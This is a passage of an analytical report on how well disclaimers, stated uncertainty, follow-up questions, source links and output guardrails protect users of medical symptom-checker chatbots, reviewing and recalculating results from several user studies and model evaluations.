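The experiment does not show whether the disclaimer stopped anyone from following the advice. Bickmore reports no effect of the disclaimer on that choice, and does not give the number of followers with and without it. It is also unclear what people would otherwise have done in the 15 extra trials in which they turned to a professional. The disclaimer protected them if they would have taken the aspirin, but the gain is much smaller if they would have looked for more information, because they were already being careful.

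The statistics need some care as well. The usual test for such counts is the chi-square, which measures how far they depart from what chance alone would produce. The paper prints a value of 43.5. A simple calculation from the published counts gives

χ² = 128 × (19 × 60 − 4 × 45)² ÷ (64 × 64 × 23 × 105) ≈ 11.9

where 45 and 60 are the trials, with and without the disclaimer, in which people chose something else, and 23 and 105 are the totals for the two outcomes. The printed probability of 0.001 fits the smaller value much better. Neither value is quite right, because the simple test assumes 128 unrelated answers and each person gave four. Someone who always calls the pharmacist will do so whatever the assistant says. The effect is probably real, but it rests on 32 people, most of them college graduates.

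Bickmore also varied how each reply began. Half opened with an accurate paraphrase of the question, and half with a garbled one based on actual speech-recognition errors. Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 trials after an accurate paraphrase and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. One participant said of the accurate paraphrase, "The trust comes right there." Participants seem to have taken it as a sign that the answer was right, though it shows only that the assistant had heard the question.

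The paper recommends such paraphrases for every query because a garbled one alerts the user to a misunderstanding. That made sense for the voice assistants of 2020, but LLM chatbots rarely garble a question and tend to include its details in their replies. If the paper's result also holds for chatbots, these accurate restatements would lead users to trust bad advice more.

### How people read a disclaimer

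A disclaimer can work only if the user notices it, understands it and thinks it applies to the answer they were given. In Bickmore's interviews, participants often didn't think it applied. One dismissed the disclaimer as the company covering itself. Another said it stated the obvious, since nobody expects a voice assistant to be a doctor. A third found that it made a spoken answer longer and more confusing.

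Others took the disclaimer seriously. One participant heard it as an instruction to do more research and not to take the assistant's word "as Gospel". Most participants described a similar reaction, which is how people should respond to a disclaimer.

Some participants also saw the disclaimer as a mark of quality. One liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", and several said it increased their confidence in the assistant and made them feel safer using it. In Todkar's (2026) survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap*, some respondents likewise took the warning as a sign of honesty, though the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect. If this reaction is common, a disclaimer could raise trust in the product while lowering trust in the particular answer, so it could increase or decrease trust overall.

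The other difficulty is that people respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Bickmore cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to warnings on products they know well, and several of his participants predicted they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

Users are likely to become habituated to a symptom checker's disclaimers, because few consultations involve a missed emergency. The hypothetical tool described earlier misses 400 emergencies in 100,000 consultations, so if every answer carries a disclaimer, only one disclaimer in 250 accompanies a missed emergency. Someone who used the tool once a month would see the disclaimer for about twenty years, on average, before the tool missed an emergency. Each of Bickmore's participants heard the disclaimer only twice, in a single session,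 so his result shows how people respond when a disclaimer is new to them.

An obvious remedy is to show the disclaimer only when it matters. Bickmore advises using warnings sparingly, while Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, with wording that adapts to the seriousness of the case. Models already adapt to seriousness a little. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, image models included disclaimers more often when the image showed something dangerous. In the study by Reis and colleagues, all four models gave stronger referral advice for more urgent questions.

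A warning that depends on the model's judgement of risk is likely to be missing when that judgement is wrong. A model that mistakes a stroke for eye strain, for example, is unlikely to add a warning about strokes. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between the share of answers to a case that were potentially harmful and the share that carried a disclaimer, so a user who treated the disclaimer as a sign of danger would have learned almost nothing from it.

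### Tests with written chatbot answers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations. Three conversations covered each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Ten of the 15 answers were accurate, seven had a disclaimer, and about half sounded tentative. Participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice, and whether they would seek a second opinion.

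The results for disclaimers were mixed. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for answers without one. (The 41% is doubtful. The paper also says that, among answers without a disclaimer, neutral replies never exceeded 21% and disagreement never exceeded 16%, and these figures cannot add up to 100%.)

The study's design could not isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because everyone saw the same 15 conversations, and accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently. Only one of the five inaccurate answers had a disclaimer, so the evidence on whether disclaimers protect people from bad advice comes from a single conversation. In that conversation, the chatbot tells a person with heartburn to "just ignore it", claiming that heartburn is never dangerous, and then adds that this is no substitute for a professional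 opinion. Nearly 89% of participants would have sought a second opinion, but 77% had also recognised that the advice was wrong, so the disclaimer may have contributed nothing. The disclaimers' wording also varied between conversations, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate.

Tone made little difference to how confident participants thought the answers sounded. On a seven-point scale, the answers written to sound confident averaged 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0. Scores differed far more by accuracy, with all five inaccurate answers between 3.9 and 4.3 and all ten accurate ones between 4.8 and 5.8. Participants seem to have rated answers as more confident when they found them plausible, whatever the wording. This suggests that adding a few words like "probably" may not make users careful, though a hesitant tone is a weaker warning than an explicit statement of uncertainty.

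These participants spotted bad advice better than the readers of GPT-3's answers described earlier, probably because much of the bad advice was crude. The most convincing of the five wrong answers, which had no disclaimer, attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. About 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

A better-controlled experiment used the notice that ChatGPT displays. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 603 American adults to six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. One group then saw the notice, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should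 check important information. Everyone rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject.

The article influenced people just as strongly whether or not they saw the notice. The researchers calculated that their data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one, which is evidence that it had none. Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI systems produce biased and invented claims. They came to trust AI less in general, but the article influenced them just as much.

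A second experiment used 620 new participants and an article full of invented experts and statistics. After the article, one group read a specific 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It also set out the main criticisms of the theory. The correction modestly reduced the article's influence. People who read both the correction and a general warning before the article held views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the article. The second experiment did not include ChatGPT's one-line notice, so Spearing and colleagues never compared the notice and the correction directly.

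People are much more likely to have political loyalties about tax cuts than about chest pain, so the result may not apply fully to medicine. Someone with worrying symptoms also has more reason to heed a warning. The researchers avoided health topics partly because false health claims could hurt participants. That was sensible, and similar caution elsewhere may help explain why so few experiments test harmful medical advice.

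If specific corrections do work better, they are still of limited use to a symptom checker acting alone. Someone has to recognize that an answer is wrong before correcting it, and a tool able to detect the error would have given a different answer.

### Less reliance on good advice too

Disclaimers did somewhat better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, one saw it with a disclaimer, and two saw it in altered forms meant to make them think harder.

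The measures could make people follow wrong advice less often, but generally by making them rely on the advice less even when it was right. Only the disclaimer helped people better choose when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a simple disclaimer made students rely less on a chatbot's wrong guidance.

The difference between the two tasks may matter for medicine. Rereading a logic question can reveal the flaw in an answer, but someone who doubts an estimate of the beans in a jar can only guess again. Deciding whether chest pain is indigestion is more like estimating the beans, because thinking harder will not reveal what an electrocardiogram would. The person can still ask somebody else, though, and Bickmore's disclaimer prompted people to do that.

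### Telling people that the advice comes from an AI

The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" is partly a label, since it tells the user what kind of source is giving the advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested how much such labels matter. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient received advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They varied the name of the source independently of the advice.

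Labelling the advice as coming from an AI had a small effect. On a five-point credibility scale, the advice scored 3.53 when labelled as from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. On a four-point scale of whether the patient should follow it, the scores were 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered at least as much. Intuitive advice scored 3.40 on the second scale and counterintuitive advice 3.12, regardless of the label.

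Even this small effect probably overstates what a label does in practice. Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice, and a label doesn't influence people who overlook it. The advice was also accurate in every version, so although the AI label made people slightly warier of good advice, the experiment did not test whether it would make them warier of bad advice.

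People who were sceptical of medicine, who agreed for example that they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Still, the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" may count in an AI's favour with people who distrust doctors.

In the chest-pain scenario, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency department, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The gap in credibility between the two was more than twice as large as in a scenario about diet. People may already be suspicious of reassurance about a frightening symptom, and a disclaimer could build on that suspicion. They may be less suspicious when the symptoms are vaguer, because reassurance is then often the intuitive advice.

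### How much could a disclaimer help at best?

Bickmore's result gives a rough upper estimate of how much a disclaimer could help with the invented tool, where 240 of the 400 people wrongly told to wait follow the advice. In the experiment, the disclaimer raised the share who would contact a professional by 23 percentage points. If all of these additional people would otherwise have followed the tool's advice, and all of them reach care in time, the share who follow it falls from 60% to about 37%, and the number who delay falls from 240 to about 146.

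A one-sentence disclaimer would spare 94 people a delay and cost the developer almost nothing. But if the extra people who contacted a professional would otherwise have looked for more information, the number who delay would stay at 240.

The true figure is probably much closer to 240 than to 146. Bickmore's participants had no symptoms, and he asked them what they would do just after they had heard a sentence about doctors. They could say "I'd call my doctor" without having to do it, whereas a real patient may face a bill, a queue or a closed surgery. Calling a doctor is also a good response to a question about cold medicine, but may be too slow for a stroke.

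Chatbot answers have also changed since 2020. Without the disclaimer, Bickmore's assistants did not suggest seeing a professional, but almost all of the chatbot answers that Reis and colleagues collected already did. Adding "I am not a doctor" to an answer that already says "see your doctor" is likely to change fewer minds. Even with such advice, users may not seek care. The man with the transient ischaemic attack stayed at home although ChatGPT had told him to inform his physician.

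The disclaimer would also reach the 1,600 people whom the tool rightly sends to hospital. If 60% of them would follow its advice without the disclaimer, 960 would go. If the disclaimer affects them as it does the others, only about 585 would go straight there, and 375 would contact a doctor first. Bickmore's experiment included no good advice, so it can't show whether this would happen. Many of the 375 would lose only a few minutes, because the doctor would tell them to leave at once. But if more than a quarter of them were harmed by the delay, the disclaimer would hurt more people than the 94 it would help on the most generous estimate.

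## Do stated uncertainty, follow-up questions and source links work better?

A disclaimer reads the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. A hedge that appears more often on wrong answers would help. The invented tool tells 88,600 people that they don't need emergency care, and it is wrong about 400 of them. If it added "I'm not sure about this" to half of the wrong reassurances and a tenth of the right ones, one in 45 of the hedged answers would be a missed emergency, compared with about one in 220 of all the reassuring answers.

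If the tool instead hedges a tenth of both, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The tool would also reassure 360 people with an emergency without a hedge, and they might take the missing hedge as a sign that they are safe.

### Calibration

The value of a hedge therefore depends on calibration, the match between how sure a system says it is and how often it is right. Here are four invented systems:

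| System | Right out of 100 answers given at "90% sure" | Right out of 100 answers given at "60% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90 | 60 |
| Overconfident | 70 | 45 |
| Underconfident | 97 | 75 |
| Uninformative | 75 | 75 |

The overconfident system's percentages are still useful, because its "90%" answers are right more often than its "60%" answers, while the last system's percentages give users no information. Good calibration alone doesn't make percentages useful either. A tool that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to pick out its mistakes.

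Researchers often summarise calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, and in each band they measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On the 500 exam questions described earlier, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found an error of 4 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for GPT-4o and 49 for Mistral-7B.

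Wrong answers given with high confidence (above 80%) made up 3.4% of GPT-5's answers and 18% of GPT-4o's. They accounted for about a fifth of GPT-5's errors and five-sixths of GPT-4o's.

Other measurements resemble GPT-4o's, partly because they tested models of its generation. *Performance of the Large Language Models* used 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so a user who distrusted only the low scores would have caught four of the 71 mistakes. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, 88% of the most serious errors came with high confidence. The share ranged from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

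GPT-5's good result may not carry over to triage. The chatbots in the psychiatric test described earlier were highly confident every time they under-triaged a case. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, which users often leave out. And a model can do well on average but poorly on some kinds of cases. In the mixed cases of dementia and depression where Nazzal's model did worst, its confidence averaged 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, a gap too small for a user to act on.

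Developers can predict a model's errors better from the probability it assigns internally to its answer than from the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that this was true of every model tested, though the gain for GPT-4o was slight. Training can also help. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a model trained to label each diagnosis as low, medium or high confidence. In a test of only 50 cases, 3.1% of its answers were confident but wrong, compared with 17.4% for a model with simpler training.

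Developers can also ask the model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. But this would probably have missed ChatGPT Health's errors on asthma, which were nearly the same every time.

### Do people follow hedged advice less?

An early experiment suggests that stating uncertainty helps a little. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group saw plain answers from a fictional AI search engine. Two other groups saw the same answers with a hedge added to the start of half of them, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in a general form for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the web.

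The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the answers were wrong. They placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. Participants got 64% of the questions right with plain AI answers, 73% with first-person hedges, and 68% with general hedges, which was not significantly better than with plain answers. The group without AI did best, at 74%, which is not surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

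Random hedges seem to have helped because they prompted people to check the answers. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. When an unhedged answer was wrong, they were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group given plain answers. So the hedges seem to have made them warier of all answers. There was no sign that they took unhedged answers as safe, although one participant described doing so: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

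The trial by Bo and colleagues, which found some benefit from a disclaimer, also tested two other measures. One shaded the words that GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The other gave the argument for an answer but left participants to work out the answer themselves. The table shows the results of these measures on the logic questions beside the results for hedges, which compare unhedged and hedged answers within the same group.

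| Measure | Task | Followed wrong advice, without and with the measure | Followed right advice, without and with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Medical questions | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| General hedge | Medical questions | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Disclaimer | Logic questions | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Shaded words | Logic questions | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| Answer left implicit | Logic questions | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |

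Every measure reduced the following of wrong advice, and all but the disclaimer also reduced the following of right advice. Many of these differences are within the range of chance, and the split by right and wrong answers was exploratory in the hedging experiment. In any case, a measure reduces the total number of mistakes only if

share of advice that is wrong × fall in following wrong advice > share that is right × fall in following right advice

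For the first-person hedge the falls are 8.4 and 3.0 points, so a hedge placed at random helps only if more than about 26% of the advice is wrong. For the general hedge and the shaded words, the threshold is about 44%. Many current models are wrong less often than that on medical questions, so hedges would have to track errors to do more good than harm. (This counts every mistake equally. A developer who worries more about missed emergencies than about unnecessary visits could justify more hedging of reassuring answers.)

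The disclaimer's apparent benefit may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested each measure's effect on the ratio between following right and wrong advice, once for the logic questions and at three cut-offs for the bean-counting task. Of these 12 tests, only the one for the disclaimer on the logic questions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If no measure had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant nearly half the time. No measure significantly changed how many final answers were right.

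On the logic questions, participants who saw the shaded words gained more confidence when they relied on the wrong source, whether the AI or themselves, than when they relied on the right one. The shading also reflects the model's uncertainty about which word to use, while users care about whether the statement is true. A model can assign a low probability to a word because several synonyms would do, and a high probability to a word in a false statement.

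The wording of a hedge also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which did not use medical questions, found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", though few speakers would consider "fairly sure" the more confident phrase. The hedges in the medical experiment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because they came before a fluent explanation with citations. Denecke and Gabarron likewise found that a tentative tone barely changed how confident an answer seemed.

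Cues unrelated to accuracy can weaken the effect of a hedge. *REL-A.I* (2025) reports that opening with a phrase like "I'm happy to help!" made people rely 30% more on the answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid hedging, since participants were less willing to use the search engine when it hedged in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without).

### Asking before answering

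A statement of uncertainty shows that a symptom checker lacks information, while a follow-up question can supply it. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people who type "bad headache" have a bleed around the brain, and that the pain began within seconds for 8 of those 10 and for 40 of the other 990. Before asking anything, a perfectly calibrated tool would put the risk at 1%, which is little help in deciding what to do. If it asks how the pain began, the risk is 8 in 48 (17%) for people who answer "within seconds" and 2 in 952 (0.2%) for everyone else. The risk would stay at 1% if the tool instead asked something that both groups would answer in the same way, such as whether the headache is unpleasant.

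The probability-based questionnaires described earlier choose their questions in roughly this way. A chatbot built on a plain LLM first has to detect that information is missing, and models aren't good at this. In the exam test where "insufficient information" was the right choice, GPT-4o picked it 38% of the time, and GPT-5 only half as often. This is a reason not to leave it entirely to the model to decide when to ask more, although answering an exam is not the same as questioning a patient. A developer can make the software ask certain questions every time, as the older questionnaires do.

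Follow-up questions could have helped in the Oxford trial, where users often left out symptoms the model needed. They could also replace some of the conditional advice that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found, because a chatbot that asks for a ketone reading can then give one clear instruction.

Better questions would not fix the second loss in the Oxford trial, between the conversation and the participant's decision, where at least half of the models' success was lost. Even if perfect questioning raised the models to the 95% they achieved with the full scenario, losing the same proportion would leave participants naming a relevant condition at most 48% of the time, about as often as the control group did with a search engine. The loss might shrink if the chatbot's questions showed users which symptoms mattered, but that is a guess.

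Tests on simulated patients can't settle whether these features work better, because such tests did not predict how well participants in the Oxford study would do. The SymptomAI study used real people, but it compared only the accuracy of the suggested diagnoses, not what users did next.

### Links that few people open

Source links let users check an answer, but only if users open them. In the hedging experiment, participants who saw AI answers clicked on at least one link for about a third of the questions, but said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Faulty memory may explain some of the difference, and some participants may have read only the titles. One participant assumed the AI was right whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

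Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, report more encouraging results from an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations were inconsistent. According to a later summary of the experiment by Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, people who clicked on the links were more often right. Careful people may be more likely to click, so this does not show that clicking made them more accurate.

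Degachi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested what makes people click on links. They gave 57 people a scripted three-part chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One part contained a factual error, and each part had two links to pages with accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each right answer. Even so, 38 of the 57 opened no links.

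The experiment compared a friendly chatbot, which used jokes and emojis, with a scientific one, which used statistics and technical terms. Participants returned to the source pages more often with the friendly version, but they followed the chatbot just as much and were no more accurate. The effect on opening links appeared to depend on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific version, while those with high health literacy opened more with the friendly one. The researchers suggest that people with low health literacy may have found the scientific version hard to understand and looked for help.

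That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the finding is weak. Only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they were split between the two versions. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least 40% of all page loads in the study. The statistical method assumes that the variance of such counts is about equal to their mean after adjusting for differences such as literacy. The variance of the raw counts was 16 times their mean, so the published p-values are probably too small.

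Participants' comments suggest that links can raise trust even when people don't check them. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot "pasted source links", but admitted not checking them. Another used chatbots to get information in one place and would have gone to Google for a separate web page. For people like this, a link is a sign of care, rather like the accurate paraphrase in Bickmore's experiment, but little indication of whether the advice is right.

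Readers who don't open a link also miss any mismatch between the source and the answer. The sources in the Delft study were accurate by design, but those in real tools aren't guaranteed to be. Some participants in the hedging experiment, who saw real Copilot answers from July 2023, checked the links and complained that an answer seemed to contradict them or that they couldn't see how it followed from them.

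Even a good source may not tell someone what is causing their symptoms. ChatGPT's reassuring answer to the man with the transient ischaemic attack was mostly true, and a link to a medical page would have confirmed it. But no general page could have told him what he needed to know, which was whether his own double vision was a stroke.

### Which of the three leads to fewer wrong decisions?

Stated uncertainty has the most direct evidence. In a randomised experiment on medical questions, participants answered more accurately when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person. The 2025 experiment gives some support for source links, but the Delft participants mostly ignored them. Follow-up questions may have the most potential because they can let the AI correct its answer before the user sees it, but the Oxford trial supports them only indirectly.

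The benefit of hedging could still be small. The first-person hedge reduced agreement with wrong medical answers by about 15% of its starting level. At that rate, hedging all 400 of the invented tool's wrong answers would reduce the number of people who delay care from 240 to about 204. If the tool hedged only when its confidence was 80% or lower, and low confidence flagged its errors as well as GPT-5's does on exam questions, the number would be about 211. With GPT-4o's calibration, it would be 234. The participants in the hedging study could also look up the answers to factual questions, while someone with chest pain would usually need an examination.

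## Do output restrictions stop dangerous suggestions?

Hedges, follow-up questions and source links work only if the user responds to them. Guardrails depend less on the user because they change the answer before anyone reads it. They block some kinds of text fairly reliably, but there is little evidence that they block plausible suggestions to wait before seeking care, which are the most dangerous output of a symptom checker.

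Developers can choose from six main restrictions, and often combine them:

| Restriction | What triggers it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Red-flag rule | A listed symptom or combination of symptoms | Emergency advice, whatever the model wrote |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Nothing, since it is always present | An answer that the instruction has influenced |
| Screening model | A draft with forbidden content | A rewritten draft |
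| Confidence threshold | A low confidence score | No answer, or a referral |
| Topic refusal | A question on a listed subject | A fixed reply |
| Crisis message | A mention of suicide or self-harm | A helpline number beside the answer |

### Rules that override the model

A questionnaire can apply red-flag rules directly because every answer is a ticked box. A chatbot receives free text, so the software first has to pick out the symptoms, using a list of keywords or a second model. It then checks them against a list of dangerous combinations and, if it finds a match, replaces the model's recommendation with emergency advice. Such a rule can only raise the urgency, so it never turns a correct warning into false reassurance.

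The override works no matter how badly the model reasons. In the ChatGPT Health test, the asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. A rule that sends patients to the emergency department when their rescue inhaler stops working would have corrected every response that under-triaged him. Rules can also check the model's draft. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when the tool under-triaged ketoacidosis, it had correctly named the condition, calling it "early" or "mild", but still recommended outpatient care. A rule triggered by the word "ketoacidosis" would have caught those errors.

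Such rules are easy to write in hindsight, but writing them beforehand would have required people to think of them and agree on which cases they cover. Doctors disagreed about whether that asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

Keyword rules can also misread what patients write. A rule that looks for "chest pain" is triggered by "no chest pain" but misses "it feels like someone is sitting on me". No rule can react to a symptom that never comes up. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text before a doctor reviews the case. Each of the 60 test cases came with ten red-flag symptoms to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, and two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%.

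The researchers point out that a good clinician would not ask about all ten. But in one case the actor playing the patient had to volunteer, near the end, that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. Until she said so, nothing in the conversation would have triggered a rule about vomiting blood.

### Instructions to the model

The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user. It might include instructions to ask about red-flag symptoms or to recommend emergency care when in doubt. The model bases its answer on both this text and the user's messages, so an instruction makes some answers less likely but doesn't rule any out.

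Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai measured the effect of one such instruction in an August 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. Doctors wrote 300 cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and the researchers gave them to six models. They counted an error whenever a model treated the invention as real. Adding a line reminding the model that the input might contain inaccuracies lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The error rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, made little difference.

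The reminder cut errors by a third on average. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that it cut them "nearly in half", which overstates the average but understates the fall for GPT-4o. Because every case contained a false detail, the experiment can't show whether the reminder also made the models doubt true details. That would matter for a symptom checker, whose users mostly describe real symptoms.

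These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study that tested nine models with more than a million prompts. The models still repeated false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes.

The largest comparison of models with and without a safety instruction appeared in September 2026, also from Mount Sinai. Researchers gave 20 open-weight models instructions that conflicted with patient safety, such as skipping recommended blood tests to reduce workload, and had them choose one of four actions. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the team tried three short reminders and ran every combination ten times. With the reminders, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% overall and decreased in 19 of the 20 models.

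The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a 2026 paper on supervising clinical LLMs, cites what appears to be the same experiment and gives the rate of harmful choices as 9.6% without social pressure in the prompt and 16% with it. If it is the same experiment, the reminder only brought the rate back to about what it was without the pressure.

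The models' answers also varied between identical runs, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. In about a fifth of the groups of ten runs, the type of answer changed, sometimes between safe and harmful. A developer who tests an instruction once and gets a safe answer therefore has little evidence that it works reliably.

Choosing from four options in a hospital scenario is very different from advising a person at home. No published 2026 test appears to compare the same symptom checker with and without a guardrail.

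### A second model that checks each reply

Vedadi and colleagues used both instructions and a separate check to stop g-AMIE from giving medical advice, because a model trained to be helpful may give a diagnosis when a worried patient presses for one. They split the work between several agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent interviews the patient and drafts each reply. A guardrail agent checks the draft for "individualised medical advice" before the patient sees it, and revises the draft if it finds any. It is limited to three attempts per reply so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

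Individualised medical advice, as the researchers defined it, covers two things:

- a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results
- a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, a test, a lifestyle change or a referral

So g-AMIE may tell a patient that chest pain has many causes, but not that this patient's chest pain is probably reflux.

To tune the guardrail agent, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 conversations between patient actors and an earlier version of the system. They used a five-point scale, from definitely not advice to definitely advice, and their agreement was 80%. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most, put 11 of the labelled turns into the agent's instructions as examples, and tested it on the rest. Its classifications matched the labels 96% of the time.

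That figure probably makes the agent look slightly better than it is, because the researchers tuned and tested the instructions on the same conversations. The conversations averaged 13 turns, and an agent that misjudges 4% of turns would misjudge at least one in about 40% of conversations that long, if its errors were independent. Some of those errors would only be needless rewrites of acceptable replies.

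In the trial, which used actors as patients, evaluators judged 90% of g-AMIE's 60 consultations free of individualised advice. The figure was 92% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restriction, and 72% for primary care doctors. The doctors had no special training for the task, and most are used to giving patients their opinion.

g-AMIE therefore gave advice in about six of its consultations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%. But the lapses seem to have been mild. The evaluators rated none of g-AMIE's consultations as definitely containing advice, compared with 15% of the doctors'. In one borderline reply, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. When another patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities. Only one evaluator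 rated each consultation, though, and the students' disagreements show that it is unclear what counts as advice.

The trial did not include g-AMIE without its guardrail agent, so it can't show how much protection the agent added beyond the instructions. The larger problem is that the agent prevents wrong advice by removing all advice, leaving a doctor to give advice later. A symptom checker can't remove all advice, because its purpose is to recommend a next step.

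Taken literally, the definition even forbids "go to the emergency department now", because that is a recommendation tailored to the patient. Someone vomiting blood shouldn't have to wait for a doctor to read the file. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, and its software would have to recognise them.

### Crisis messages

Many chatbots already have one such exception. When software detects a mention of suicide or self-harm, it displays a helpline number beside the model's answer. ChatGPT Health shows a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States.

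Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven invented patients who had suicidal thoughts. They wrote two descriptions of each patient, one with findings such as blood test results and one without, and submitted each description 16 times with small variations. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

One patient, a 27-year-old man, had a suicide method in mind. The banner with the helpline number appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also listed normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. The results may have made the message look more like a routine medical query, but that is a guess. In both versions, ChatGPT Health advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the study's doctors considered acceptable.

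Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the study, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably when a patient had not described a method. The counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared for one of the six versions in which the patient had identified a method and three of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that the banner was erratic is much stronger, and that alone is a serious problem in a feature meant for people in danger.

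Detection can work much better than this. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a filter that a national telehealth provider used on patient messages. A keyword search picked out possible crises, and a simple statistical classifier, trained on 721 messages, then scored them. Among more than 102,000 messages in October 2022, the system caught 98% of the crises, and about a third of its alerts were false. Crisis specialists received the alerts and typically triaged the messages within 8 to 13 minutes, down from nine hours. People may write differently to a chatbot than to their health provider, so the filter might work less well on chatbot messages. But a needless banner barely inconveniences the user, so a chatbot's developer could accept many more false alerts than the telehealth provider did.

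### Why "this can wait" gets through

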